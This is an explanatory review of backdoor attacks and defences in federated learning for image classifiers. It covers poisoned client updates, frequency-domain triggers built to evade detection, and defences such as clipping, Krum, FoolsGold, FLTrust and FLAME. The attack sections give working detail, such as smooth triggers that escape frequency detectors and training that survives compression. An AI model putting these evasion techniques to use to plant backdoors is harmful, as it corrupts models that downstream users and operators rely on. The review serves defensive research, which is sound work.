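# Detecting backdoors in federated learning by inspecting gradients and frequencies, and why stealthy triggers escape

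## How a backdoor enters federated learning and what a defender can inspect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones running a keyboard app or hospitals in a research network. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients. Because the server never checks the data, a dishonest client can plant a backdoor. This is hidden behaviour that makes the finished model give an output the attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

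The server's operator has to look for a backdoor mostly in what the clients send. Some defences compare the clients' changes directly, by their length or direction. Others first convert numbers into frequencies, much as an equaliser splits sound into bass and treble, and look for unusual structure there. Researchers who propose these defences often report that almost none of the backdoor survives, while those who propose attacks report evading the same kinds of defence. Judging between these reports requires being precise about what a client sends and how a trigger changes it.

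### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A round starts when the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights, or parameters) written $w_t$. Client $k$ then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch of data, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

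$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. The fractions add up to one, so the same rule also reads as the old model plus an average of changes:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

The difference $\Delta_k$ is the client's update, the sum of its local gradient steps. A client with 500 examples, batches of 50 and two passes over its data takes 20 steps, but the server receives only their sum. Defence researchers usually mean this sum when they speak of inspecting "gradients".

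Clients' updates can cancel out when averaged. Suppose three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples change one model weight by +0.4, 0 and −0.2. The average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0, so the weight doesn't change even though two clients moved it.

If the server weights clients by dataset size, a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks and defences, therefore gives every selected client the same weight, which is a tenth each in a round of ten clients.

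### Measuring a backdoor

A neural network can be backdoored without federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of some training images, changed the labels of those images, and retrained the network. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor. On digits with the lit pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The same method worked on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office. With a yellow Post-it note on the sign, their network read it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

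Such an attack is described by the model's clean accuracy and the attack success rate. For example, an attacker might want a digit classifier to label any image with a lit corner pixel, the trigger, as 7. The test set has 100 images, ten of each digit. If the model classifies 97 of the unmodified images correctly, its clean accuracy is 97%. The attack success rate is measured by adding the trigger to the 90 images that do not show a 7. If the model labels 81 of those as 7, the rate is 81 out of 90, or 90%.

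Leaving out the real sevens follows the definition in *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks by several cooperating clients. A healthy model labels the ten real sevens as 7, so counting them would give a failed attack a 10% success rate. This happened in the experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), where the attacker's label was "bird" and a tenth of the images were birds, so a failed attack scored 10%.

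A trigger can be invisible, and it can work without any change to the input. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, which the attacker adds to the input, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of it. For example, Bagdasaryan's team trained models to classify green cars as birds. An unaltered picture of a green car activates that backdoor, so checking its pixels for tampering would reveal nothing.

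### What poisoned data does to an update

The simplest malicious client follows the training procedure faithfully on doctored data. In the main image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 20 of the 64 images in each of the attacker's batches carried the backdoor feature and the false label, and the other 44 were ordinary. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its images, so each local step starts from

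$$g = \tfrac{44}{64}\, g_{\text{ordinary}} + \tfrac{20}{64}\, g_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The first term pushes the weights roughly where an honest client with the same ordinary images would push them, and the second pushes them towards linking the trigger to the label. The client sends the total of both pushes over its local steps. The researchers mixed the images so that the model would learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on its main task. The mixing also makes the malicious update harder to detect by inspection, because a good part of it comes from training on ordinary images.

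Averaging then dilutes the attacker's update. In a round of ten equally weighted clients, nine tenths of the average comes from the others, and honest training in later rounds tends to erase what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that plain data poisoning with a pixel pattern on 5 images in each batch of 64 never raised the success rate above 10%, the share of images that already belong to the target class, birds. Dao and colleagues let attackers control 10% of the clients for 300 rounds, with 20 poisoned images per batch of 64. A fixed pixel pattern then reached an average success rate of 58.2% over the last 30 of those rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two experiments differ in the number of poisoned images, the duration of the attack and other settings, so they do not show which factor mattered most. The second does show that an attacker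 can have some success by poisoning data alone, without altering the resulting update. An attacker who wants faster results can multiply the update before sending it, which counteracts the averaging but makes the update's length conspicuous.

### Why honest updates differ too

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, which makes a malicious update harder to find. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn independently from the same source. McMahan and colleagues built their algorithm for data that are not IID. One user's phone does not hold a representative sample of everybody's photos, and they write that the error measured on one client's data can be "an arbitrarily bad approximation" to the error over all clients.

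Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, sort these differences by what varies. Clients can differ in their labels, as when hospitals specialise in different diseases, in their inputs, as when phones in a city and in the countryside photograph different things, or in how much data they have. In experiments, researchers usually imitate label skew by randomly dividing a public dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more lopsided each client's share of the classes. Dao and colleagues use an α of 0.5 and list earlier studies at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An update that stands out at 0.9 may be unremarkable at 0.2, so detection rates from different papers are hard to compare.

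The usual tool for comparing updates is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. A simple example shows the defender's difficulty. Suppose a model has only three weights. An honest client with mostly cat pictures sends the update (3, 1, 0), and an honest client with mostly dog pictures sends (1, 3, 0). A malicious client with cat pictures uses the third weight for its backdoor and sends (3, 1, 1). The two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while the malicious update and the honest cat update have a similarity of 0.95. A rule that rejected the client least like the others would therefore reject the honest client with dog pictures and keep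 the malicious one. If the attacker multiplied its update by ten, all these similarities would stay the same, and only a check on length would detect the change.

Real models have millions of weights, and a backdoor may leave a larger or more regular mark than this one, but the problem is general. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server should accept even clients whose models have low accuracy and stray far from the global model, because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from unusual users. Late in training, honest updates mostly reflect each client's peculiarities. Averaging cancels these peculiarities, but a defender who inspects the updates one by one still sees them.

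### Who can see what

A defender could in principle examine the input that carries the trigger, the update, or a frequency transform of either, but different parties have access to different data. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the server operator can read the updates in every round, a client can read the models it receives in the rounds it joins, and the raw data never leave the device.

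| Object | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|
| Training images with the trigger | The malicious client that made them |
| Inputs to the finished model | Whoever runs the model on them |
| A client's update | That client and, normally, the server |
| Frequencies of an image | Anyone who holds the image |
| Frequencies of an update | Anyone who holds the update |

Some systems, however, use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

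The server could try to reconstruct a client's images from its update, a technique called gradient inversion. It guesses an image, computes the gradient that image would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the computed gradient matches the one it received, often using cosine similarity to measure the match. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried this on a range of image networks and concluded that reconstruction appears improbable in modern configurations tuned for performance, even for batches of one image. Their conclusion does not extend to a server that already has a good generative model of the client's data, which can do considerably better. However, a server looking for unknown triggers can hardly rely on having such a model.

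A trigger that people cannot see does not guarantee an update that a server cannot detect. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that every backdoor has to alter the model's parameters, however faint its trigger. It also reports that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in the model's internal representation of its inputs than attacks with crude visible patches, because the network needs more influential features to pick up a weak signal. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures a backdoor's traces separately in the input, the internal representations and the parameters, because a model can look normal by one measure and abnormal by another.

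In federated learning, the server has no images, so it can't run the image tests that a paper may use to show that its trigger is stealthy. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that the attack would escape the server's checks on updates. An update may also pass the server's checks while installing a trigger that any user would notice in an image.

### Turning a list into frequencies

The transform that recurs in this field is the discrete cosine transform, or DCT. It rewrites a list of $N$ numbers as $N$ coefficients, each of which gives the amount of one cosine wave in the list. The first wave is flat and the later ones oscillate faster and faster. For a list $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ the coefficients are

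$$X_j = c_j \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} x_m \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j(2m+1)}{2N}\right)$$

with $c_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $c_j = \sqrt{2/N}$ for all the others.

The transform turns the constant list 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 0, 0, 0. The only nonzero coefficient belongs to the flat wave and is proportional to the list's average. The alternating list 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 0, 0.77, 0, 1.85. Its first coefficient is zero because its average is zero, and its largest coefficient belongs to the fastest wave. A slower wave also contributes because the fastest wave does not alternate evenly (its values at the four points are 0.38, −0.92, 0.92 and −0.38). In both cases, the squares of the coefficients add up to 4, as do the squares of the original numbers. Engineers call that sum the energy, and 85% of the alternating list's energy is in the highest frequency.

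For an image, the transform runs along rows and columns. Smooth areas such as sky have mostly low-frequency energy, while sharp edges and fine checkered patterns have more high-frequency energy. Some triggers may therefore show up in an image's frequencies even when a person looking at the image would miss them.

The case for transforming updates is less direct, because the DCT is invertible and, with the constants above, preserves lengths and angles. Two updates therefore have the same cosine similarity before and after the full transform, so a defender can gain only by treating the coefficients unequally. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) does this by keeping only the low frequencies of each client's weights.

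The other reason is that the result depends on the order of the list. If the alternating list is rearranged as 1, 1, −1, −1, the coefficients become 0, 1.85, 0, −0.77, with most of the energy now in the slowest wave that is not flat. The order of pixels in a photograph is meaningful because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of the scene. The order of weights in a neural network is partly arbitrary, since swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections reorders the weights without changing the network's outputs. Comparisons between clients still make sense because all of them inherit the same order from the server's model. But "low frequency" has a less clear meaning in an update than in a picture, and experiments are needed to find out whether backdoors disturb those coefficients.

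### The usual attacker

Most studies assume that the attacker fully controls some clients and nothing else. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can choose the compromised clients' training data and training settings, edit the weights before sending them, and change its behavior from round to round. It cannot alter the server's aggregation or the honest clients' training.

The attacker is also assumed to control only a minority of clients, since a defence that looks for outliers fails once most clients are malicious. Fereidooni and colleagues allow any share below half. Fenaux and colleagues state the same limit as $m \le \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ malicious clients among $n$. This permits 9 out of 20, but they stop at 8 because Krum, one of the defences they test, needs a slightly larger honest majority. Dao and colleagues use 10% malicious clients.

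The share of malicious clients varies from round to round, even when their share of the population is fixed. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random each round, it draws one attacker on average and none in about a third of the rounds. Lian and colleagues found that most of the multi-attacker studies they reviewed report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many take part per round, even though the second number determines how much poison reaches the model.

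The papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and what data the server has. The attackers in *BackFed* do not know the server's aggregation rule, while those in *Hammer and Anvil* know the rule, its parameters and every honest update before they send their own. Dao and colleagues give the server no clean data because, they argue, this would conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Fenaux and colleagues give it a small clean set, 1% to 4% of the size of the training data, to repair the model after aggregation. A defence can therefore succeed under one set of assumptions and fail under another without either experiment being wrong.

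## Measurements of the frequencies that triggers leave in images

A trigger changes an image, and that change has its own frequencies. Researchers first measured these frequencies to detect triggers that people overlook. Others then built triggers that such a check would miss. Most of this work concerns centralized training, in which one party holds all the images.

### Why a sharp patch leaves high frequencies

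A row of eight pixels with only the middle two lit has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The DCT turns this row into 0.71, 0, −0.92, 0, 0.71, 0, −0.38, 0. About 32% of the energy is in the upper four of the eight frequencies.

The same amount of light can instead be spread into a gentle hump, with pixel values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0. Its coefficients are 0.71, 0, −0.63, 0, 0.14, 0, −0.04, 0, and only about 2% of the energy is in the upper half. The first coefficient is the same as the patch's because the average brightness is the same. Slow waves alone can nearly reproduce the hump, but the patch also needs fast waves because its brightness jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels.

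The frequency transform is linear, so adding a trigger to a photograph adds the trigger's coefficients to the photograph's. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so even a modest amount of extra energy there can stand out.

### Eight triggers and a detector

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) compared the average DCT spectra of clean images with those of images carrying one of eight published triggers. Five of these were the white square from *BadNets*, another square, a watermark, a nature photograph and a faint overlay of Hello Kitty. Two were computed perturbations meant to escape notice, and the last was a facial feature, such as a smile, drawn by a generative network. The averages covered 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of faces. A few triggers did not suit one dataset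 or the other and were not used there. Every trigger applied added strong high-frequency components, and the result was the same on two sets of traffic signs.

They attribute these components to the sharp edges of small patches, to one of the computed perturbations being high-frequency noise itself, and to the high-frequency marks that generative networks leave when they enlarge an image. They attribute the traces of the Hello Kitty overlay to the mixing of two unrelated images, but the cartoon's hard outlines are a more likely source. A weighted average of two images has the weighted average of their coefficients, so mixing cannot create high frequencies that neither image had.

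The team then trained a neural network to tell clean spectra from suspicious ones. In place of real triggers, the researchers added white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or a faint second image to clean images, and trained the network on the spectra of the clean and altered versions. Across three datasets, it detected 98.5% of the triggered images on average. Its lowest rate was 90.5%, for the *BadNets* square on CIFAR-10, where a classifier trained on pixels instead of frequencies detected 1.4%. The training alterations did not include the exact test triggers but were similar to them, because the researchers chose alterations that follow the same general methods as the attacks.

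Half of each test set was clean, so the reported accuracies imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean faces, 2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of the clean German traffic signs. If one sign in a thousand carried a trigger, an operator with a 12% false-alarm rate would have to deal with about 120 flagged clean signs for every triggered one.

The detector also transferred poorly to new kinds of pictures. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the German traffic signs, it caught at least 96% of the signs with each kind of trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones cut the false alarm rate to about 17%, but it also cut the detection rate for the Hello Kitty overlay from 96% to 46%. A defender therefore needs clean images that closely resemble the ones it will check.

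*3S-Attack* (2025) trained a frequency detector on known triggers. The detector also recognised some unfamiliar triggers, but it missed the paper's own, which alters only a few frequencies.

### Smooth triggers

Zeng's team showed that existing triggers were easy to detect, then looked for one without the high-frequency traces. Blurred versions of ordinary patterns worked badly, with an average success rate of 76%, and they lowered clean accuracy to 76%, from 85.5% without an attack. The team then used optimisation to search for a pattern that was both smooth and easy for a network to learn. A small CIFAR-10 classifier trained with this pattern in a tenth of its images gave triggered images the attacker's label 97.25% of the time and kept a clean accuracy of 84.5%. The average spectrum of the triggered images looked like that of natural images.

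On traffic signs, the original detector still flagged 55% of the images with a smooth trigger. The researchers also retrained their CIFAR-10 detector on examples of the smooth trigger. It then classified clean and smooth-triggered images with 82% accuracy and caught 89% of images with blurred triggers it had not seen, which limited the attack's success to about 20%. But this defender had a copy of the strongest trigger, and the unseen blurred triggers were cruder. The experiment didn't test the detector against a new smooth trigger optimised just as carefully.

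An operator could also remove the high frequencies from every image without checking which are suspicious. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested this against a fine checkered trigger by setting a block of high-frequency DCT coefficients to zero. Strong filtering weakened the original trigger, but a coarser, lower-frequency version largely survived. This filtering works only if the trigger is in the frequencies it removes.

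### Triggers placed directly in the frequencies

An attacker can also create a trigger by changing some of an image's frequency coefficients and transforming the result back into pixels. Each change adds a faint wave across the whole image. In a 32-by-32 image, for example, changing one DCT coefficient by 16 units changes no pixel by more than 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Because the trigger is spread across the image, defences that search for a small suspicious region have no patch to find.

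*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, an attack that changes middle and high frequencies in an image's colour information. Human eyes are less sensitive to colour than to brightness. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all five datasets tested.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, trained a clean network, measured which frequencies disturbed its predictions most, and put the trigger at those frequencies. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack on a standard network had a success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the trigger used the least sensitive frequencies instead, the success rate on ImageNet was only 0.3% and 22.6% in two trials at the same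 poisoning rate.

The attack in *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) alters the low frequencies of medical images. A Fourier transform describes an image by the strength and position of each wave. FIBA mixes the strengths of the low-frequency waves with those from another picture but leaves the positions unchanged, which keeps the anatomy in place. Its success varied greatly with the task. It succeeded 99.5% of the time in classifying skin lesions, while in kidney scans it made the model label 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy organ. In endoscopy videos, where it was meant to make the model mistake image artefacts for instruments, it succeeded 16.6% of the time. That task was hard for every attack tested, and a plain white patch succeeded 10.5% of the time.

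Researchers usually report a trigger's visibility as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts the typical difference between two images into decibels. A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger. When pixel values run from 0 to 255, 40 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.5 per pixel, and 20 decibels to about 25.

| Attack | Reported success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on 16 ImageNet classes | 40.9 dB on CIFAR-10, 37.7 dB on ImageNet |
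| Sensitive frequencies (Hammoud and Ghanem) | 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 87.7% on ImageNet | 46 to 48 dB on ImageNet |
| FIBA (Feng and colleagues) | 99.5%, 71.4% and 16.6% on three medical tasks | None of their own; 18.1 dB on ImageNet according to Hammoud and Ghanem |

These figures depend a good deal on the settings. Hammoud and Ghanem report 44.9 decibels for FTrojan on ImageNet, 7 more than its inventors measured on their own selection of ImageNet pictures. PSNR is also a limited measure of visibility because it averages the error over the whole picture. A 6-by-6-pixel patch that differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range is easy to see, yet in a 224-by-224 image it would score about 37.5 decibels, almost exactly FTrojan's value at that size. Feng's team supports its claim of invisibility with example images and maps of the differences, and notes that stronger mixing causes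 abnormal shading in the kidney scans.

### Whether frequency triggers show up in frequencies

Researchers disagree about whether a frequency check would find these triggers. Wang and colleagues used three standard outlier detectors to rank images by how unusual their spectra were. Poisoned images made up 5% of the data and about 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images, so the ranking was hardly better than chance. But *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) describes the FTrojan and FIBA triggers as visible in the frequency domain. Qiao, Liu and colleagues also write in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) that frequency inspection can detect them.

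The studies disagree partly because they assume different things about what the inspector has. Qiao's team illustrates the traces by comparing each poisoned image with its clean original and amplifying the difference five times. A defender normally has only one version of the image, and a small regular change can be lost among the natural differences between photographs. A classifier trained on examples, as in Zeng's work, might still learn to recognise such a change. Wang's outlier test does not rule this out, because its detectors were given no examples of triggers.

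Attackers have started to design triggers to evade both kinds of inspection. Qiao and colleagues search for small changes to a few low frequencies and report that the resulting trigger resists frequency inspection and filtering. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) argues that randomly varying the angle of a fractal trigger brings its spectrum closer to that of natural images, but the phase shifts in the paper's proof would not change the strength of any frequency.

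Processing the images can work where detection fails, but it can also lower accuracy on clean images. Wang's team smoothed the images with a mild Gaussian blur, which cut FTrojan's success on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to 26% but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 70%. On traffic signs, another filter cut success to 3.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. Hammoud and Ghanem found that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, almost completely disabled their trigger. But an attacker who expects compression can prepare for it by adding compressed copies of the poisoned images to the training data. When Hammoud and Ghanem did this, the success rate stayed above 80% even under compression strong enough to lower clean accuracy by 10%.

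### A frequency trigger in personalised federated learning

In personalised federated learning, each client has a model partly adapted to its own data. Some researchers had expected this to weaken backdoors, because the adaptation might erase what malicious clients had contributed. In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger that removes part of an image's zero-frequency component, which represents average brightness, and adds noise at selected frequencies. They simulated 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected 10 clients in each of 400 rounds. Clients shared most of the model but kept their own normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

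The stronger version of the attack had a success rate of 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the German traffic signs. Under the same conditions, the ordinary *BadNets* patch reached 94.9% and 94.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an earlier attack on personalised learning reached 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for DCInject. Most of these gaps are no larger than the reported standard deviations. Since even the plain patch worked, the experiment gives more support to the claim that this form of personalisation offers little protection than to the claim that an attacker needs frequencies to defeat it.

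DCInject had a clearer advantage over the patch after the researchers applied I-BAU, a method that tries to make a trained network unlearn its backdoors. On one network, DCInject's success rate fell only to 90.3%, while the patch's fell to 58.6%. On another, the success rates of the two versions of DCInject fell to 66.4% and 88.8%, and the patch's fell to 9.5%.

Birhan and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but give no PSNR or other measure of visibility. They also do not test any defence that inspects clients' updates, so their results do not show whether a server could have spotted the malicious clients. Fereidooni and colleagues did test FreqFed, which inspects clients' weights, against a trigger placed in a frequency band.

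### What a server can do without the images

The detectors described so far need an image to examine. An honest client could use one to check pictures collected from elsewhere for planted triggers, but a malicious client would skip the check. The operator of a finished model could screen incoming images if it could tolerate the false alarms and the attacker had not chosen a smooth trigger.

The server has no client images. It could ask clients for their images' spectra, but it could reconstruct an image from its full spectrum, and a dishonest client could send the spectrum of a clean image instead. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers image-frequency classifiers unsuitable for federated learning because they require access to data with triggers. This objection does not quite apply to Zeng's detector, which learned from artificial alterations. The server could train such a detector on public images,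 but it would have no client images to run it on.

The server cannot assume that a high-frequency trigger produces a high-frequency update, because an update's frequencies depend on the order of the model's weights, not on the order of an image's pixels.

The server does have the model, however, and could measure how it responds to different frequencies. Hammoud and Ghanem do this by adding a faint wave of one frequency to a batch of labelled images, recording the error rate, and repeating this for every frequency. The error rates form a map of the network's sensitivity to each frequency. Networks with a *BadNets* or blended trigger gave maps that looked very different from a clean network's, while Hammoud and Ghanem's own attack changed the map only mildly. They compare the maps by eye and give no detection rate. A server would need some labelled images for this test, though not the clients'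 own. A suspicious map of the combined model would not identify the client responsible.

Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach*, give the server artificial images instead. Their defence, CLIP-Fed, uses a generative model to make pictures from descriptions such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. The server adds a visible block of pixels to these pictures, takes the DCT of both versions, and measures how much they differ in each frequency band. The seventh-lowest band differed most. Gai's team does not state how many bands there were, and the bands get wider towards the high frequencies, so the frequency of the largest difference is known only roughly. This result also comes from pixel blocks, and a smooth or low-frequency trigger could well cause the largest difference in another band.

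CLIP-Fed uses this measurement to choose the frequency band in which the server adds noise to the artificial images, so that they resemble pictures with triggers. It does not use the measurement to identify malicious clients, which it filters out by clustering the clients' models. The server then uses the noisy images to clean the combined model with help from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. With the full defence, the success rate of a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 2.8%. Gai and colleagues tested the defence without each of its two cleaning steps, but not without the frequency noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing which band to disturb.

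## Defenders' experiments that compare updates in gradient space

The server has no images, but it normally receives every client's update and can compute statistics that might separate malicious updates from honest ones. Researchers have proposed such statistics since 2017. They test them by simulating the server, the honest clients and the attackers, so they know which updates are malicious and can count how many the defence misses. The original results of the methods from 2017 to 2021 are now mostly of historical interest because attackers have adapted to those methods. But newer defences reuse parts of them, and researchers still run them for comparison in most papers.

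### Capping the length

An attacker who multiplies its update to survive the averaging also makes it long. Norm clipping shrinks every update that is longer than a chosen limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

A shorter update passes unchanged, while a longer one keeps its direction and ends up with length $M$.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, 2019) tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Their attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, so the trigger was a style of handwriting. Each round included thirty clients, one of them malicious. With a limit of 3 on the length of each update, the attacker could move the model by at most about 3/30, or 0.1, per round. This stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy, since 90% of honest updates were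 shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 stopped the attack only when the server also added a little random noise to the model.

Clipping is based on the assumption that a backdoor needs a long update. An attacker who controls many clients or can take part in many rounds doesn't need one, because short updates add up. Sun's team tested an attacker who knew the clipping limit, but noted that a better attacker might search directly for the most harmful update within it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the method on Reddit comments, and three backdoors still had success rates of about 60% to 70% with clipping. A server could set a tighter limit, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

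### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Krum, the best-known early method, came from research on machines that fail or lie in arbitrary ways, which computer scientists call Byzantine failures. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum of updates tolerates even one such machine. The reason is simple. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$ and the attacker, client $n$, wants the result to be $U$. It can send

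$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as $U$ whatever the honest clients sent.

Krum avoids this by choosing one update instead of adding them all. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest}(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

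The update with the lowest score becomes the new change to the model. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several low-scoring updates.

The original guarantee assumes that honest updates lie close together. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition, which requires $n \ge 2f+3$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and limits how much honest gradients can vary. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, an honest gradient's expected squared distance from the mean gradient must be less than about 1/91 of the mean's squared length. This is very hard to satisfy late in training, because the mean shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain.

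Newer proofs don't need this condition. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that a slightly modified Krum has a squared error of at most $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$ times the honest updates' variance, or 8 times in the same example. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense. However, these proofs limit only how far the server's result can be from the honest average. When honest clients differ a lot, a backdoor can fit within that distance.

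### Similarity among colluders

Krum treats updates as suspect when they are far from the rest. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which instead flags updates that are too similar to each other. It is designed to counter an attacker who runs many fake clients, known as sybils. Because the sybils all train towards the same backdoor, their updates should resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do.

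The server adds up each client's updates over past rounds to get a vector $H_i$, and then gives the client a weight that depends on its closest match:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Honest clients can resemble a colluder by chance. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains that FoolsGold therefore has a pardoning step, which lowers a client's similarity score if the client it resembles looks more suspicious. The server then assumes that at least one client is honest and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold does not need an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

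This defense needs honest clients to have diverse data, because those with similar data look like colluders. It can miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to match, and attackers who vary their updates.

### Agreement with a trusted update

Comparing clients with each other is risky when many of them may be malicious. *FLTrust* (2020) gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, from which it computes a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client then gets a trust score, its cosine similarity to the reference, with negative values set to zero. The server also rescales each update to the reference's length before averaging:

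$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad t_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$$

In the paper's own tests on six datasets, models trained this way performed as well as unattacked models, even when a large share of clients were attackers.

FLTrust doesn't need most clients to be honest, but the server's clean data must resemble the clients' data. An honest client gets a score near zero if its data produce an update in a direction unrelated to the server's, while a malicious client that trains mostly on ordinary images can get a clearly positive score.

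### Clustering, clipping and noise together

*FLAME* (2021) combines several of these ideas on the view that no filter will catch every malicious update. Its server does the following in each round:

1. It computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of client models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. The smallest group allowed is just over half the clients, so there can be only one, and the server rejects every client outside it.
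3. It measures how far each client's model is from the global model, takes the median $S$ of these distances, and clips the remaining updates to length $S$.
4. It averages them and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every weight.

The noise is meant to remove whatever remains of a backdoor after clustering and clipping, which reduce how much noise is needed. In a test on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that cut clean accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and clean accuracy was 100%.

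*FLAME* also tested older defences against Bagdasaryan's constrain-and-scale attack, in which the attacker trains its model with a penalty for looking unusual. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time against Krum on Reddit text, CIFAR-10 and the device traffic. FoolsGold reduced the success rate to 0% on Reddit, where users differ greatly, but left it at 100% on the other two datasets. FLAME reduced it to 0% on all three.

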